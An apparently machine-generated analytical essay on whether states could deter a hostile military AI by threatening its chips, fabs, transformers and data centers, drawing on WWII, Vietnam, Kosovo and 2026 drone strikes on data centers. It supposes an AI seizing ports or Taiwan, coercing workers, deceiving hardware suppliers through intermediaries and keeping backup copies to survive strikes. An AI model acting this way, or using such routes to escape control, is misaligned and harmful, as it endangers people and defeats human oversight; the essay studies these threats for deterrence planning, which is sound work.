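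If new chips stopped arriving, the AI would mainly lose growth. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The world's total was on course to grow by about 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026, to 48 million. If companies added 2.5 times as much in 2027 as in 2026, the total would reach about 128 million. If no new chips arrived and 9 percent of the existing ones failed, it would fall to about 44 million. An AI that expected to share in that growth would keep about nine-tenths of its present compute, but would have about two-thirds less than it expected. That loss would matter little to an AI planning a war of a few weeks.

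States could also cut the AI off from new chips while keeping the fabs running for their own use. Suppose the AI holds a tenth of the world's compute and loses 9 percent of its chips each year, while the world's total grows 2.5 times a year. Its share would fall to about 1.3 percent in two years. A cutoff puts more pressure on the AI than destroying the fabs, because destroying them would also stop its opponents' growth and because the states could restore the AI's supply if it complied. The cutoff depends on stopping the AI's buyers from getting chips.

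The threat to destroy fabs is hard to believe even between governments. American and Taiwanese officials have suggested that TSMC's fabs would not survive a Chinese takeover. Ferguson finds this unconvincing because the same fabs give the United States its lead in compute. The threat would be more credible against an AI that had captured the fabs and kept all their output, because the United States would then lose much less by destroying them.

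### Transformers and gas turbines

Large transformers change the voltage between power lines and the sites they serve. They usually last for decades, so an AI would need new ones mainly after an attack or when it wanted to expand. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average delivery time in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects power plants to the grid.

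Manufacturers build most large transformers to order. Workers wind the copper coils partly by hand and stack the core from a special electrical steel that few mills produce. The finished unit can weigh hundreds of tons, so moving it may take a special rail car or truck and months of planning. An AI could store a spare beside each data center in advance. The spare would cost a few million dollars at a site where the chips cost billions, and states would have to destroy it as well.

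Gas turbines need more regular maintenance. A large turbine running continuously usually needs major work on its hottest parts after about three years, including new blades cast from nickel alloys. GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan dominate the market for the largest models. GE Vernova expected to end 2025 with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations, and planned to make about 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026. At that rate, a new customer would wait about four years. Smaller turbines and piston engines can arrive sooner, which again helps an AI that needs only a modest site.

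An AI might be able to seize a working version of either machine from a closed factory or a neighboring power plant instead of buying a new one, but it would need people or robots to move and connect the equipment.

### What robots can make and repair in 2026

Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The federation expected 575,000 in 2025 and more than 700,000 in 2028, which implies roughly 610,000 in 2026. Most industrial robots are arms fixed to a floor or a rail. They weld car bodies, spray paint, stack boxes and place components on circuit boards, reliably because the parts arrive in the same position every time. Chip factories are also highly automated, and overhead vehicles carry wafers between tools.

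There are far fewer humanoid robots. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped in 2025, and early forecasts for 2026 reached 50,000 or more. They have done best at repetitive carrying and loading. Figure, an American company, reported in November 2025 that its robots at a BMW plant in South Carolina had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. The robots' forearms failed more often than any other part.

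Failures like that are central to *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars. Lee sees obstacles in the hardware, because robot hands lack the touch and fine control of human ones, and a prototype may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days. Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than hardware does, and she thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful without a new factory. The BMW trial fits Lee's worry about repairs, but the robot worked for 1,250 hours at a single task, so the trial doesn't show what the same robot could do with better software.

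Robots also depend on their own supply chains. A humanoid needs dozens of motors, precision gears, bearings, batteries, cameras, force sensors and an onboard computer. Many of the motors use rare-earth magnets, and China makes about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets. Elon Musk said that China's April 2025 restrictions on magnet exports had affected Tesla's Optimus robot. The onboard computers need advanced chips, so an AI that used robots to end its dependence on fabs would still need fabs to make the robots' chips.

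Lee adds that humanoids often lose out to a cheaper arrangement in which a specialized machine does 95 to 99 percent of a task and a person does the rest. This raises output without removing the person, who may have to be at a mine in Chile or in a crawl space with a fiber cable. People still do some of the work at every link:

| Link | Main dependence in 2026 | Work people still do |
|---|---|---|
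| Lithography machines | ASML and its suppliers | Assemble and align the machines, install them, service them in fabs |
| Processors | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Repair tools, adjust settings, find the causes of defects |
| Memory and packaging | Three memory makers, and TSMC for packaging | Repair tools, test parts, solve production faults |
| AI servers | Contract manufacturers and data center staff | Connect cables and cooling pipes, replace failed parts |
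| Grid equipment | A few large makers, special steel and castings | Wind coils, assemble and transport units, repair lines |
| Robots | Chinese magnets, precision gears, advanced chips | Assemble robots, replace worn joints, handle unusual cases |
| Raw materials | Mines and refineries in many countries | Maintain heavy machines, drill, blast, repair roads and pipes |

Much of the skill of making chips isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of specialists know which setting prevents which fault on a particular machine. Cotra answers that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a very capable AI could recover some of it by experiment. Experiments in a fab are slow, though, because a wafer takes months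 to go through the process.

### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

The research group AI Impacts argues that if a powerful AI suddenly killed everyone today, as some writers fear one could, it would probably destroy itself as well, because people run the power plants, make the spare parts and manufacture the GPUs. The group expects GPUs to last five to seven years.

The power would probably fail long before the chips did, once the diesel ran out or the gas pipelines stopped. An AI with solar panels and batteries, or a well-maintained hydroelectric dam, could last much longer. The slow loss of chips would become its main problem only in that case.

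AI Impacts says the AI might learn to run the whole supply chain, but it couldn't be confident of succeeding without practice, and people would notice an AI making its own chips much more easily than they would detect hidden intentions. The argument also assumes that the AI has long-term goals. An AI without them might accept its own destruction, though it would also have less reason to want everyone dead.

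A reader objects in a comment under the post that it overstates the difficulty by overlooking partial solutions that an AI would find if it looked for them. One is stockpiling spare chips, transformers and turbine blades, which would give the AI more time to learn what it lacked, although purchases on that scale would be hard to hide.

A more serious objection is that an AI could keep people alive and use their labor. AI Impacts replies that the AI would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, and that these people are spread across the world and harder to persuade than a small, selected group. This seems to overstate the cooperation required, because most of them already do this work for a salary. A technician at one of ASML's suppliers doesn't know where every chip will end up. An AI with money would need only a company willing to buy hardware for it, and the company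 might not know who was paying.

Egan notes that smugglers have given China access to advanced chips despite American export controls, which shows that such purchases are possible. A few hundred smuggled servers could run many copies of a model with a trillion parameters. Replacing a campus with hundreds of thousands of chips would be much harder, because few companies buy on that scale and their suppliers know them. An AI could therefore use payment and deception to keep a small operation running, but it would struggle to restore a large one after an attack.

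An AI that seized Taiwan by force would hold the fabs and many of the engineers who run them, but it would still need ASML's spare parts, chemicals from abroad and electricity, which Taiwan generates mostly from imported fuel. Engineers could also resist quietly by leaving a machine slightly out of adjustment, which can ruin weeks of production. The AI might struggle to tell such sabotage from an ordinary fault unless it already had much of the engineers' knowledge.

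Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. If automation cut that number to thousands or hundreds, she argues, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors would be enough. Lee agrees that an AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces long before robots could replace them, but he doubts that people would put up with this and expects that the AI would need many more than a thousand of them.

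AI Impacts' argument therefore gives an AI with long-term goals a good reason not to kill everyone in 2026, but little reason not to seize a port. If a war spared the chip industry and its workers, the AI could still get most of what it needed from them, unless governments and companies refused to supply it in response.

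## What have wartime attacks on power, factories and data centers achieved?

Like a military AI, governments at war depend on factories, fuel and electricity, and their enemies have bombed all three since the Second World War. In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine began attacking data centers too. The attacks often did severe damage, but the countries attacked usually found ways to compensate, and few governments gave in as a result.

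### Ball bearings and oil in Germany

In 1943 American planners looked for a product that all of German war industry needed but few factories made. They chose ball bearings, about half of which came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt. A planner today might pick TSMC's fabs for similar reasons. After the war the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large team of officers and civilian experts, studied German records and questioned officials to find out what raids on such targets had achieved. Its summary report on Europe appeared in September 1945.

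American bombers first attacked Schweinfurt on August 17, 1943, losing 36 of about 200 aircraft. Bearing production there fell in September to 35 percent of its earlier level. The Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in a second raid on October 14 and did not return for four months. Germany used that time to recover. An official with broad powers over workers and materials spread production to other places, engineers redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearings, and manufacturers drew on their stocks. The machine tools had also survived better than the buildings around them. Output had recovered fully by the autumn of 1944, and the survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

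Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that arms production would have stopped within four months if the Allies had kept attacking all the bearing plants. The Allies never did this, so his claim is a guess, but the attacks on oil lend it some support.

Germany made much of its fuel from coal in a small number of synthetic oil plants. From May 1944, Allied bombers attacked these plants, returning whenever one restarted. Monthly output fell from 316,000 tons before the attacks to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Up to 350,000 people, many of them forced laborers, worked on repairing and dispersing the plants. The largest plant, Leuna, averaged 9 percent of its capacity from the first attack until the end of the war, but keeping it there took 22 attacks and more than 6,500 bomber flights. The fuel shortage grounded aircraft and cut pilot training. Early in 1945,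 Soviet forces overran some 1,200 German tanks that had too little fuel to maneuver.

None of this persuaded the German government to stop fighting, and it held out until Allied armies had occupied most of the country. In Schelling's terms, the oil campaign worked as brute force, not coercion, although the Allies were demanding unconditional surrender, which left little to bargain over.

### Fuel in North Vietnam

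North Vietnam had no refineries and imported its fuel, mostly through the port of Haiphong, so its storage tanks looked like a weak point. American aircraft struck the main depots at Hanoi and Haiphong on June 29, 1966. By the end of July they had destroyed about 70 percent of the country's large bulk storage, according to the Pentagon Papers, the US Defense Department's secret history of the war. But North Vietnam had already moved much of its fuel into drums and small buried tanks around the country. Damage to the known dispersed sites was 7 percent, according to the same history. Tankers kept arriving and unloaded into barges.

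That summer a group of scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. Part of the reason was that communist forces there needed few supplies from outside. American intelligence estimated in the mid-1960s that they needed only about 34 tons a day, which seven trucks could carry. Bombing could make such small deliveries more expensive but could hardly stop them.

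### Electricity in Iraq and Serbia

On the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, American missiles scattered carbon filaments over Iraqi switchyards to short-circuit them, and aircraft followed with explosives. The Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993), which the US Air Force commissioned, estimated that the attacks put almost 88 percent of Iraq's generating capacity out of use by damaging plants or cutting them off from the grid. Several months later, output was still about a quarter of its prewar level. Civilians lost electricity, clean water and sewage treatment.

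The military effect is harder to establish, because command posts and air defenses had their own generators. The coalition also bombed telephone exchanges and the bridges that carried fiber-optic cables, but Baghdad could still order its army out of Kuwait on the night of February 25. Iraq had accepted a Soviet plan for withdrawal three days earlier, on terms that Washington rejected. The loss of electricity may have contributed to the decision to withdraw, but five weeks of attacks on the Iraqi army in Kuwait may have too.

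During the 1999 war over Kosovo, NATO used attacks on Serbia's electricity almost purely as a threat. On the night of May 2, its aircraft dropped carbon filaments on switchyards, cutting power to about 70 percent of the country. Engineers restored most of it within a day. NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, told reporters that the alliance now had its finger on Yugoslavia's light switch. Later in May, NATO hit the power system with ordinary bombs, and the blackouts lasted longer.

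The Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, accepted NATO's terms on June 3. Stephen Hosmer of RAND argued in *The Conflict over Kosovo* (2001) that Milošević expected far worse bombing if he refused. This is the strongest modern evidence that punishment can work, and it fits Schelling's view that opponents give in to avoid damage still to come. But Russia had also stopped backing Milošević, and NATO was talking more openly about a ground invasion. Because the bombing of the power grid coincided with these and other pressures, nobody can measure its separate effect.

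### Ukraine's grid since 2022

Russia began large-scale attacks on Ukraine's power system in October 2022. By 2023, according to the IEA, Russia had occupied, destroyed or damaged about half of Ukraine's generating capacity, and its missiles and drones had damaged about half of the large substations. Crews repaired what they could, and grid operators rotated power cuts among neighborhoods. Ukraine could also import electricity because it had connected its grid to Europe's a few weeks into the war, and in April 2023 it was exporting again.

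The recovery ended in spring 2024, when Russia concentrated its attacks on power plants, which take much longer to replace than most grid equipment. Ukraine lost about another 9 gigawatts of generating capacity and could import less than 2 gigawatts at the time.

Russia has tried to deny Ukrainian civilians power, heat and water to wear down their resistance, as Blann, Morton and Binkley (2026) explain in *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to an ‘energy ceasefire’*. Four years after the first large attacks, Ukraine was still fighting and was bombing Russian refineries in return. Ukraine had adapted more slowly than Germany did in 1943, but it had kept enough electricity to keep fighting.

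### Does denial work better than punishment?

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape studied 33 air campaigns, from the First World War to Iraq, to find out when bombing makes a government give up something it could still fight for. He found that hurting civilians rarely worked. Governments conceded when bombing convinced them that their military plans would fail, a strategy Pape calls denial.

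Vietnam illustrates Pape's argument because the North fought in two ways. Until 1968 it mainly supported guerrillas who needed few supplies, and the bombing achieved little. In 1972 it invaded the South with tanks and artillery, which needed a lot of fuel and ammunition. In his account, American bombing then helped defeat the invasion and brought Hanoi to an agreement.

Pape wrote the value of continued resistance, R, as:

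R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

B is the benefit a government hopes to gain by holding out, and p(B) is its chance of getting it. C is the cost of holding out, and p(C) is the chance of suffering it. A government concedes when R drops below zero. B, p(B), C and p(C) correspond to G, q, L and c in the condition for deterrence, which also includes r, the chance of an attack even if the AI refrains.

Punishment raises the cost, while denial lowers the chance of success. Pape thought punishment usually failed because governments fight over things they value very highly, especially territory, and conventional bombs can't do enough harm to outweigh them. Governments also ration goods, evacuate cities and suppress dissent, and people under attack tend to blame the attacker. The earlier example, with c = 0.5 and r = 0.1, shows why high stakes matter:

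| Gain from acting (G) | Loss needed to deter if q is 0.6 | Chance of success (q) needed to deter if L is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | More than 75 | Below 0.8 |
| 100 | More than 150 | Below 0.4 |
| 200 | More than 300 | Below 0.2 |

Threatening an AI with losses and defending against its attacks both get harder as the stakes rise. But the threatened loss can't exceed what the AI has to lose, while good defenses can in principle keep pushing its chance of success toward zero.

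In *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate* (2000), the main reply to Pape, Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman objected to asking whether air power succeeds or fails by itself. They argued that a government usually faces several pressures at once, and that bombing can make it more likely to concede without being decisive, as they believed happened in Serbia. This is a fair objection to sorting campaigns into successes and failures, but Pape's broader finding has held up reasonably well. In *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter statistically tested air campaigns from 1917 to 1999 and found that attackers succeeded more often when the target's forces were vulnerable, but that the vulnerability of its civilians made no clear difference.

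All these studies are a weaker guide to deterrence than to compellence, because their cases come almost entirely from wars in which deterrence had already failed. If a threat to bomb works, there is no bombing campaign to study. Schelling also had good reasons for thinking that it is easier to deter an adversary from acting than to make it reverse what it has done. The record may therefore make threats against infrastructure look weaker than they are.

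### Iran's attacks on Amazon

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that hosted American forces. In March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Banks and payment platforms lost service. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

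In April drones hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again, according to *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026). That spring another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate military targets. Vogt and Kollars note in their Modern War Institute article that the list included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

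Amazon divides each region into availability zones, each with one or more data centers, so that customers can keep running if one zone fails. The drones damaged several zones in the same region, which Amazon said was more than its services could withstand. They also damaged buildings and power equipment, and water from fire suppression soaked some of what remained. Schweinfurt's machine tools survived the bombing fairly well, but servers seem much more vulnerable to the fire and water that follow a strike.

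On September 15, six months after the first attacks, Amazon announced that it couldn't recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. It was still trying to recover data in the other two UAE zones. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies of data they could still reach. Amazon was replacing the equipment.

Moving was slower for customers whose data had to stay in the country. Jabbour's *When data centres become targets* cites an insurance platform in the UAE that needed regulatory approval to move its work abroad temporarily. An AI that ignored the law wouldn't face that delay, but it too would have to find enough free machines elsewhere.

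### The UAE changes its building plans

The attacks also affected a much larger project, a 5-gigawatt AI campus that the UAE and American companies were planning on a 26-square-kilometer site in Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

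Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) cites six people familiar with the project. Four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country, some possibly underground. Officials were considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, including military data. Sources also described plans for interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. The first phase was to go ahead with added protection.

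Reuters couldn't establish how close the government was to a final plan or what the changes would cost. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details. The redesign was still a proposal. Governments whose weapons programs came under attack also moved them underground.

### Russia and Ukraine attack each other's data centers

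Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications in mid-September 2026. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought Moscow was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after battlefield setbacks, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure*. Strikes on September 23 disrupted internet service for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, as Nelon (2026) reports in *Russian Strikes Hit Ukrainian Data Centers, Disrupting Internet for About 100,000 Households*. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, said Russian attacks damaged about ten data centers in Kyiv that month, according to Hanna Pervak of Radio Svoboda.

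On September 25 Russia damaged a Datagroup data center in Ukraine, but the company said all its services kept running from backup sites. A Russian strike the next day forced a Cosmonova data center to shut down, which interrupted several television channels. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports both attacks and quotes Russia's Defense Ministry, which said the data centers processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. The ministry later claimed to have disrupted soldiers' internet access, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). If so, the strikes were partly denial, but the ministry offered no evidence that they had caused any Ukrainian operation to fail.

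Ukraine responded with attacks on Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and much of its cloud computing. On October 8 drones hit the company's data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. NetBlocks, which monitors the internet, measured connectivity on Yandex's network at about 70 percent of normal that day, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*. Yandex moved work to its other sites but warned that customers might not be able to get new cloud capacity.

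On October 9, drones disabled several modules of the Kaluga data center. The Ukrainian company that made the drones called the center Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). On October 11, a third strike took a site near Vladimir offline.

The outages spread beyond Yandex to major banks, shops and news websites because many other companies used its infrastructure. People couldn't order taxis, make payments or check their email. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* explains why the third strike was so disruptive. Yandex had six major data centers and regularly practiced shutting one down and moving its work to the rest. The attacks left two fully shut and a third partly disabled, and an analyst said the company had run out of spare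 capacity.

Practicing for the loss of one site didn't help much when three were lost, because the remaining sites need enough spare capacity to take over the work. Six sites of equal size can carry on without one only if they normally use no more than 83 percent of their total capacity. That limit falls to 67 percent for two losses and 50 percent for three. A commercial company has little reason to leave half its machines idle. An AI preparing for war might have a reason to, but it would get no use from those machines in the meantime.

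Some Yandex services, including search, maps, taxis and mail, were returning by October 11, but the company could not say when it would finish restoring its payment service, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). By November 10 Yandex had restored access to about 97 percent of the affected cloud customers' data, and the rest was permanently lost. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) reports that customers who had turned on automated backups lost no data.

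Replacing the equipment may take Yandex much longer. Martin notes in his Council on Foreign Relations article that the damaged sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which use Nvidia A100 chips that Russia can't easily replace because of American export controls. He expects the strikes to set back Russian AI but to have minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already far behind.

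The number of chips supports that view. When Yandex's three machines entered the world supercomputer rankings in 2021, they had about 3,800 A100s in total. An A100 has roughly a third of the computing power of an H100, so the machines equaled about 1,200 H100s, less than a thousandth of Colossus 2. Even if Yandex has expanded them since, the strikes of 2026 show what drones can do to ordinary cloud data centers and small AI clusters, but no one has yet attacked a campus with hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

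### Did the data center strikes coerce anyone?

In Vogt and Kollars' view, Iran's aims included punishing American companies and the regional organizations that relied on them, and threatening more strikes if its demands went unmet. No government is publicly known to have met an Iranian demand because of these strikes. Amazon said it would rebuild. The UAE continued to host American troops and work with American technology companies, and it redesigned its campus in response to the danger. The redesign will probably make the campus more expensive, so Iran did impose a cost, but the extra spending goes toward making the next attack less effective.

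Iran has also tried to deter further fighting by threatening the remaining data centers. In October its security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. The March strikes make this threat easier to believe, and most of the region's data centers are still standing, so Iran has plenty left to threaten. But if the war doesn't resume, it will be hard to know how much the threat contributed, since Iran's enemies have other reasons to avoid more fighting.

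Russia's campaign provoked retaliation within a month. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that Kyiv described the attacks on Yandex as a response to Russia's strikes on similar Ukrainian targets, and that they were the first on data centers in Ukraine's campaign against the Russian economy. Days later Ukraine hit another data center, which was being built by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Each side had shown that it could hurt the other this way, but this hadn't deterred either from attacking.

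On October 11, the day of the third Yandex strike, President Donald Trump announced that Russia and Ukraine had agreed to an "energy ceasefire". The timing might suggest that the strikes contributed to the agreement. Russian attacks on energy sites continued that evening. Ukrainian drones appeared to spare Russian refineries the following night, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Refinery Strikes Pause After Trump Ceasefire Announcement* (2026). On October 13 Russia hit no Ukrainian energy targets for the first time since the announcement, according to *Russia hits no energy targets in Ukraine for first time*, a Reuters story carried by KSL.

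The data center strikes probably had little to do with the agreement. Trump had announced a similar one on September 14, weeks before the first attack on Yandex, and nothing had come of it. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, offered to stop striking refineries if Russia stopped striking the grid, and did not mention data centers. The United States also had its own interest, because Trump's announcement followed a diesel export deal intended to lower American fuel prices. Maksym Kotsiuruba of Ukraine's Channel 5 reports that the Kremlin rejected a broader 60-day truce on October 12.

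Zelenskyy's offer still shows how threats against infrastructure might lead to a bargain. Each side could hurt the other, so each could offer to stop in return for the other's restraint. States could make the same kind of offer to an AI by promising to leave its power supply alone as long as it left theirs alone. But the AI would have to believe the promise, and it would have reason to doubt it because drones have hit power plants hours after an announced ceasefire.

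### Which lessons apply to an AI?

Much of the theory behind bombing cities and power grids assumed that civilians would suffer, turn against the war and put pressure on their government. In practice, people often rallied around the government or had no way to influence it. An AI has no population whose suffering would put pressure on it, so bombing couldn't coerce it this way. But the failure of punishment against governments doesn't show that it would fail against an AI, because many of Pape's explanations for that failure concern nationalism and political repression, and an AI that cared about its data centers would bear their loss directly.

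The evidence on working capacity applies more directly to an AI. A German general without fuel could still make plans, but an AI that lost the data center it used for planning might immediately lose the ability to plan until it found other machines. The oil campaign took four months to bring German synthetic fuel production close to zero, while Yandex's customers noticed the loss of its Sasovo data center the same day. This makes data centers promising targets for denial if the AI has little spare capacity and the states can find the machines it is using.

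In 1943, Allied planners knew that Germany needed ball bearings but underestimated how many it could do without. States threatening an AI could make the same mistake, particularly because nobody has a complete map of the world's AI compute. They would need to know which sites the AI used, how much free capacity it had elsewhere and how much computing its operation required. An AI that could run its war from a few racks would resemble the North Vietnamese army of 1966, which was hard to stop by bombing supply lines because it needed only seven truckloads a day. An AI coordinating a large fleet against several well-defended countries would be closer to the army of 1972, which needed far more supplies and was more vulnerable to bombing.

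A single strike would be unlikely to destroy an AI, because its weights are data and it could restore them wherever it had a backup, as Amazon's and Yandex's customers could with their own data. Germany couldn't copy the Leuna plant to another city in this way. The AI's equipment would be harder to replace. Amazon had money, suppliers and a skilled workforce, and it still hadn't restored its damaged zones after six months. An AI without willing workers would have to compete for existing machines, and it might have to take them by force.

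An AI could also try to keep the attackers away. Heavy bomber losses over Schweinfurt gave Germany four months to recover, whereas the oil plants had no such pause because the bombers kept returning. Drones make repeated attacks much easier to sustain, since losing one kills no aircrew. But an AI with military power would presumably have air defenses, and if it expected to shoot down most of the weapons aimed at its data centers, the threat of repeated strikes would deter it less.

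Finally, even if an AI had no morale, the people who own its land and buildings, supply its electricity and insure its equipment would. Iran aimed its threats at people in this position. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that insurance for data centers in the Gulf has become more expensive, although the UAE and its partners kept building. They expected to profit from the data centers and had a powerful ally to help protect them. A landlord or power company that discovered it was supplying an uncontrolled military AI would have much less reason to accept the risk, and it could cut the AI off without using force.

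## Would an AI count the loss of infrastructure as a punishment?

A threat of punishment works only if the AI would mind the loss, and nobody knows what an AI with its own goals would want. The theory of AI goals offers a possible way around this problem, in three steps:

1. Almost any goal takes computing and energy to achieve.
2. Almost any AI would therefore be worse off if states destroyed its data centers and power supply.
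3. States can therefore deter an AI by threatening those things, without knowing its final goals.

An AI needs computing and energy to pursue most goals. But losing them may matter little to an AI that has copies elsewhere or finishes its work before the missiles arrive. Even an AI that would mind the loss may act despite the threat if it has more to gain.

### Do all goals need computing and energy?

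Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would want many of the same things as means to those goals. Its best-known advocates are the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot that wants only to win chess games. It can't win any if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. It would also gain from more computing power and money for chess books and tutors. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, lists five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: survival, unchanged goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

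Several philosophers doubt that inference. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that resources can be useful to an agent without the agent going after them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds no better than even odds that a perfectly rational AI with randomly chosen desires would choose to protect its survival or acquire resources. He does find that such an AI would be biased toward keeping its desires unchanged and toward choices that leave it more choices later.

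These objections weaken the case for deterrence less than they weaken the prediction that an AI would seize power. A threat against data centers requires only that the AI would be worse off without the ones it has, even if it doesn't want more.

Gallow offers one clear exception. An AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources, because doing so would delay the delivery. After the delivery, it has no use for the resources it already had.

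How much an AI would mind losing infrastructure also depends on how it values possible outcomes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, contrasts an "easy to please" agent, which finds most outcomes nearly as good as the best one, with a "hard to please" agent, which finds most of them nearly worthless. An easy-to-please AI mainly wants to avoid a few disasters, which could include losing its data centers. A hard-to-please AI wants to reach the few outcomes it prizes, so if it has little chance of reaching them peacefully, the threat puts little that it values at risk. States that knew nothing about an AI's goals could guess that it needed electricity, but not how much it would risk to keep its supply.

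### What would losing one site cost?

The AI's loss, L, has two parts that states could try to estimate separately:

L = V × (1 − k)

V is what the AI would expect to gain from its infrastructure from the time of the strike onward if the strike didn't happen. k is the share of V it would expect to gain even if the strike did happen, through copies, rebuilt sites or a successor. The loss L is therefore V(1 − k). If V is 100 and k is 0.4, L is 60, as in the earlier example of an AI with backups.

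V shrinks as the AI finishes its work, but it may not reach zero, because machines can stay useful even for a modest goal. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there really were 32, though each check would bring much less benefit than the last. An AI that had taken a port might similarly want its data center to help hold the port, but it would give up less to keep the data center than it would have before the attack.

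Copies raise k unevenly because, as Yandex found, spare capacity covers only the first losses. If an AI has ten equal data centers and needs eight to run its war, a threat against one site is weak, even if that site cost billions to build. A threat against three at once is much stronger.

Omohundro says that when many copies of a system are running, losing any one of them is "less catastrophic". He still expects each copy to want to survive, because it can be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of the others'. Bostrom gives survival less weight, arguing that software that can duplicate itself exactly need not care much about one particular body, and that keeping its goals intact is in a sense more fundamental. An AI that trusted a successor to want the same things might therefore accept its own destruction. If V is 100 and the AI is 80 percent confident that a successor would achieve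 as much, k is 0.8 and L is only 20.

An AI that didn't care which copy of it survived would still mind losing most of the compute that any copy could use, because a successor would need machines too. To deter such an AI, states would have to threaten the total supply of compute, which is far harder than threatening a building.

Copies might also care only about themselves. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for paying AIs to cooperate, discusses whether one running copy of a model would value payments to another. If it wouldn't, a threat to a data center would strongly affect the copies running there, even if duplicates existed elsewhere. But the copy commanding the drones might be in a safe data center, and it would then have no reason to care what happened to the others.

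If a destroyed site can be rebuilt, the AI loses only the time that rebuilding takes, which could be more than two years if the site needs a new large transformer. Whether a two-year delay matters depends on what the AI is trying to do and on who might take advantage of the delay.

### Four AIs consider the same port

Deterrence holds when the extra loss from acting, (c − r) × L, is greater than the expected gain, q × G. With the starting values from the earlier example, c − r is 0.4 and the expected gain from the port is 0.6 × 50 = 30, so L must exceed 75. The values that follow are invented to show how the AI's goal changes the result.

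Suppose an AI wants to hold a territory for the next 30 years and values each year at 10. A strike would put it out of action for two years, a loss of 20. That alone would not deter it, because 0.4 × 20 is only 8. But a rival could take the territory during those two years. If the AI sees a 50% chance of that, it also expects to lose half the value of the remaining 28 years, or 140. L is then 160, the left side is 0.4 × 160 = 64, and the threat works. Most of the loss comes from what the rival might do, so the same strike would be a much weaker deterrent to an AI with no rivals.

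An AI that wants only to take the port, and has no plans for afterward, is very hard to punish because V is zero once the port has fallen, and so is the left side. Denial is also weaker against this AI. Suppose better defenses cut q from 0.6 to 0.05. The attack is still worth 2.5, and since the AI has no other use for its machines, it may as well try.

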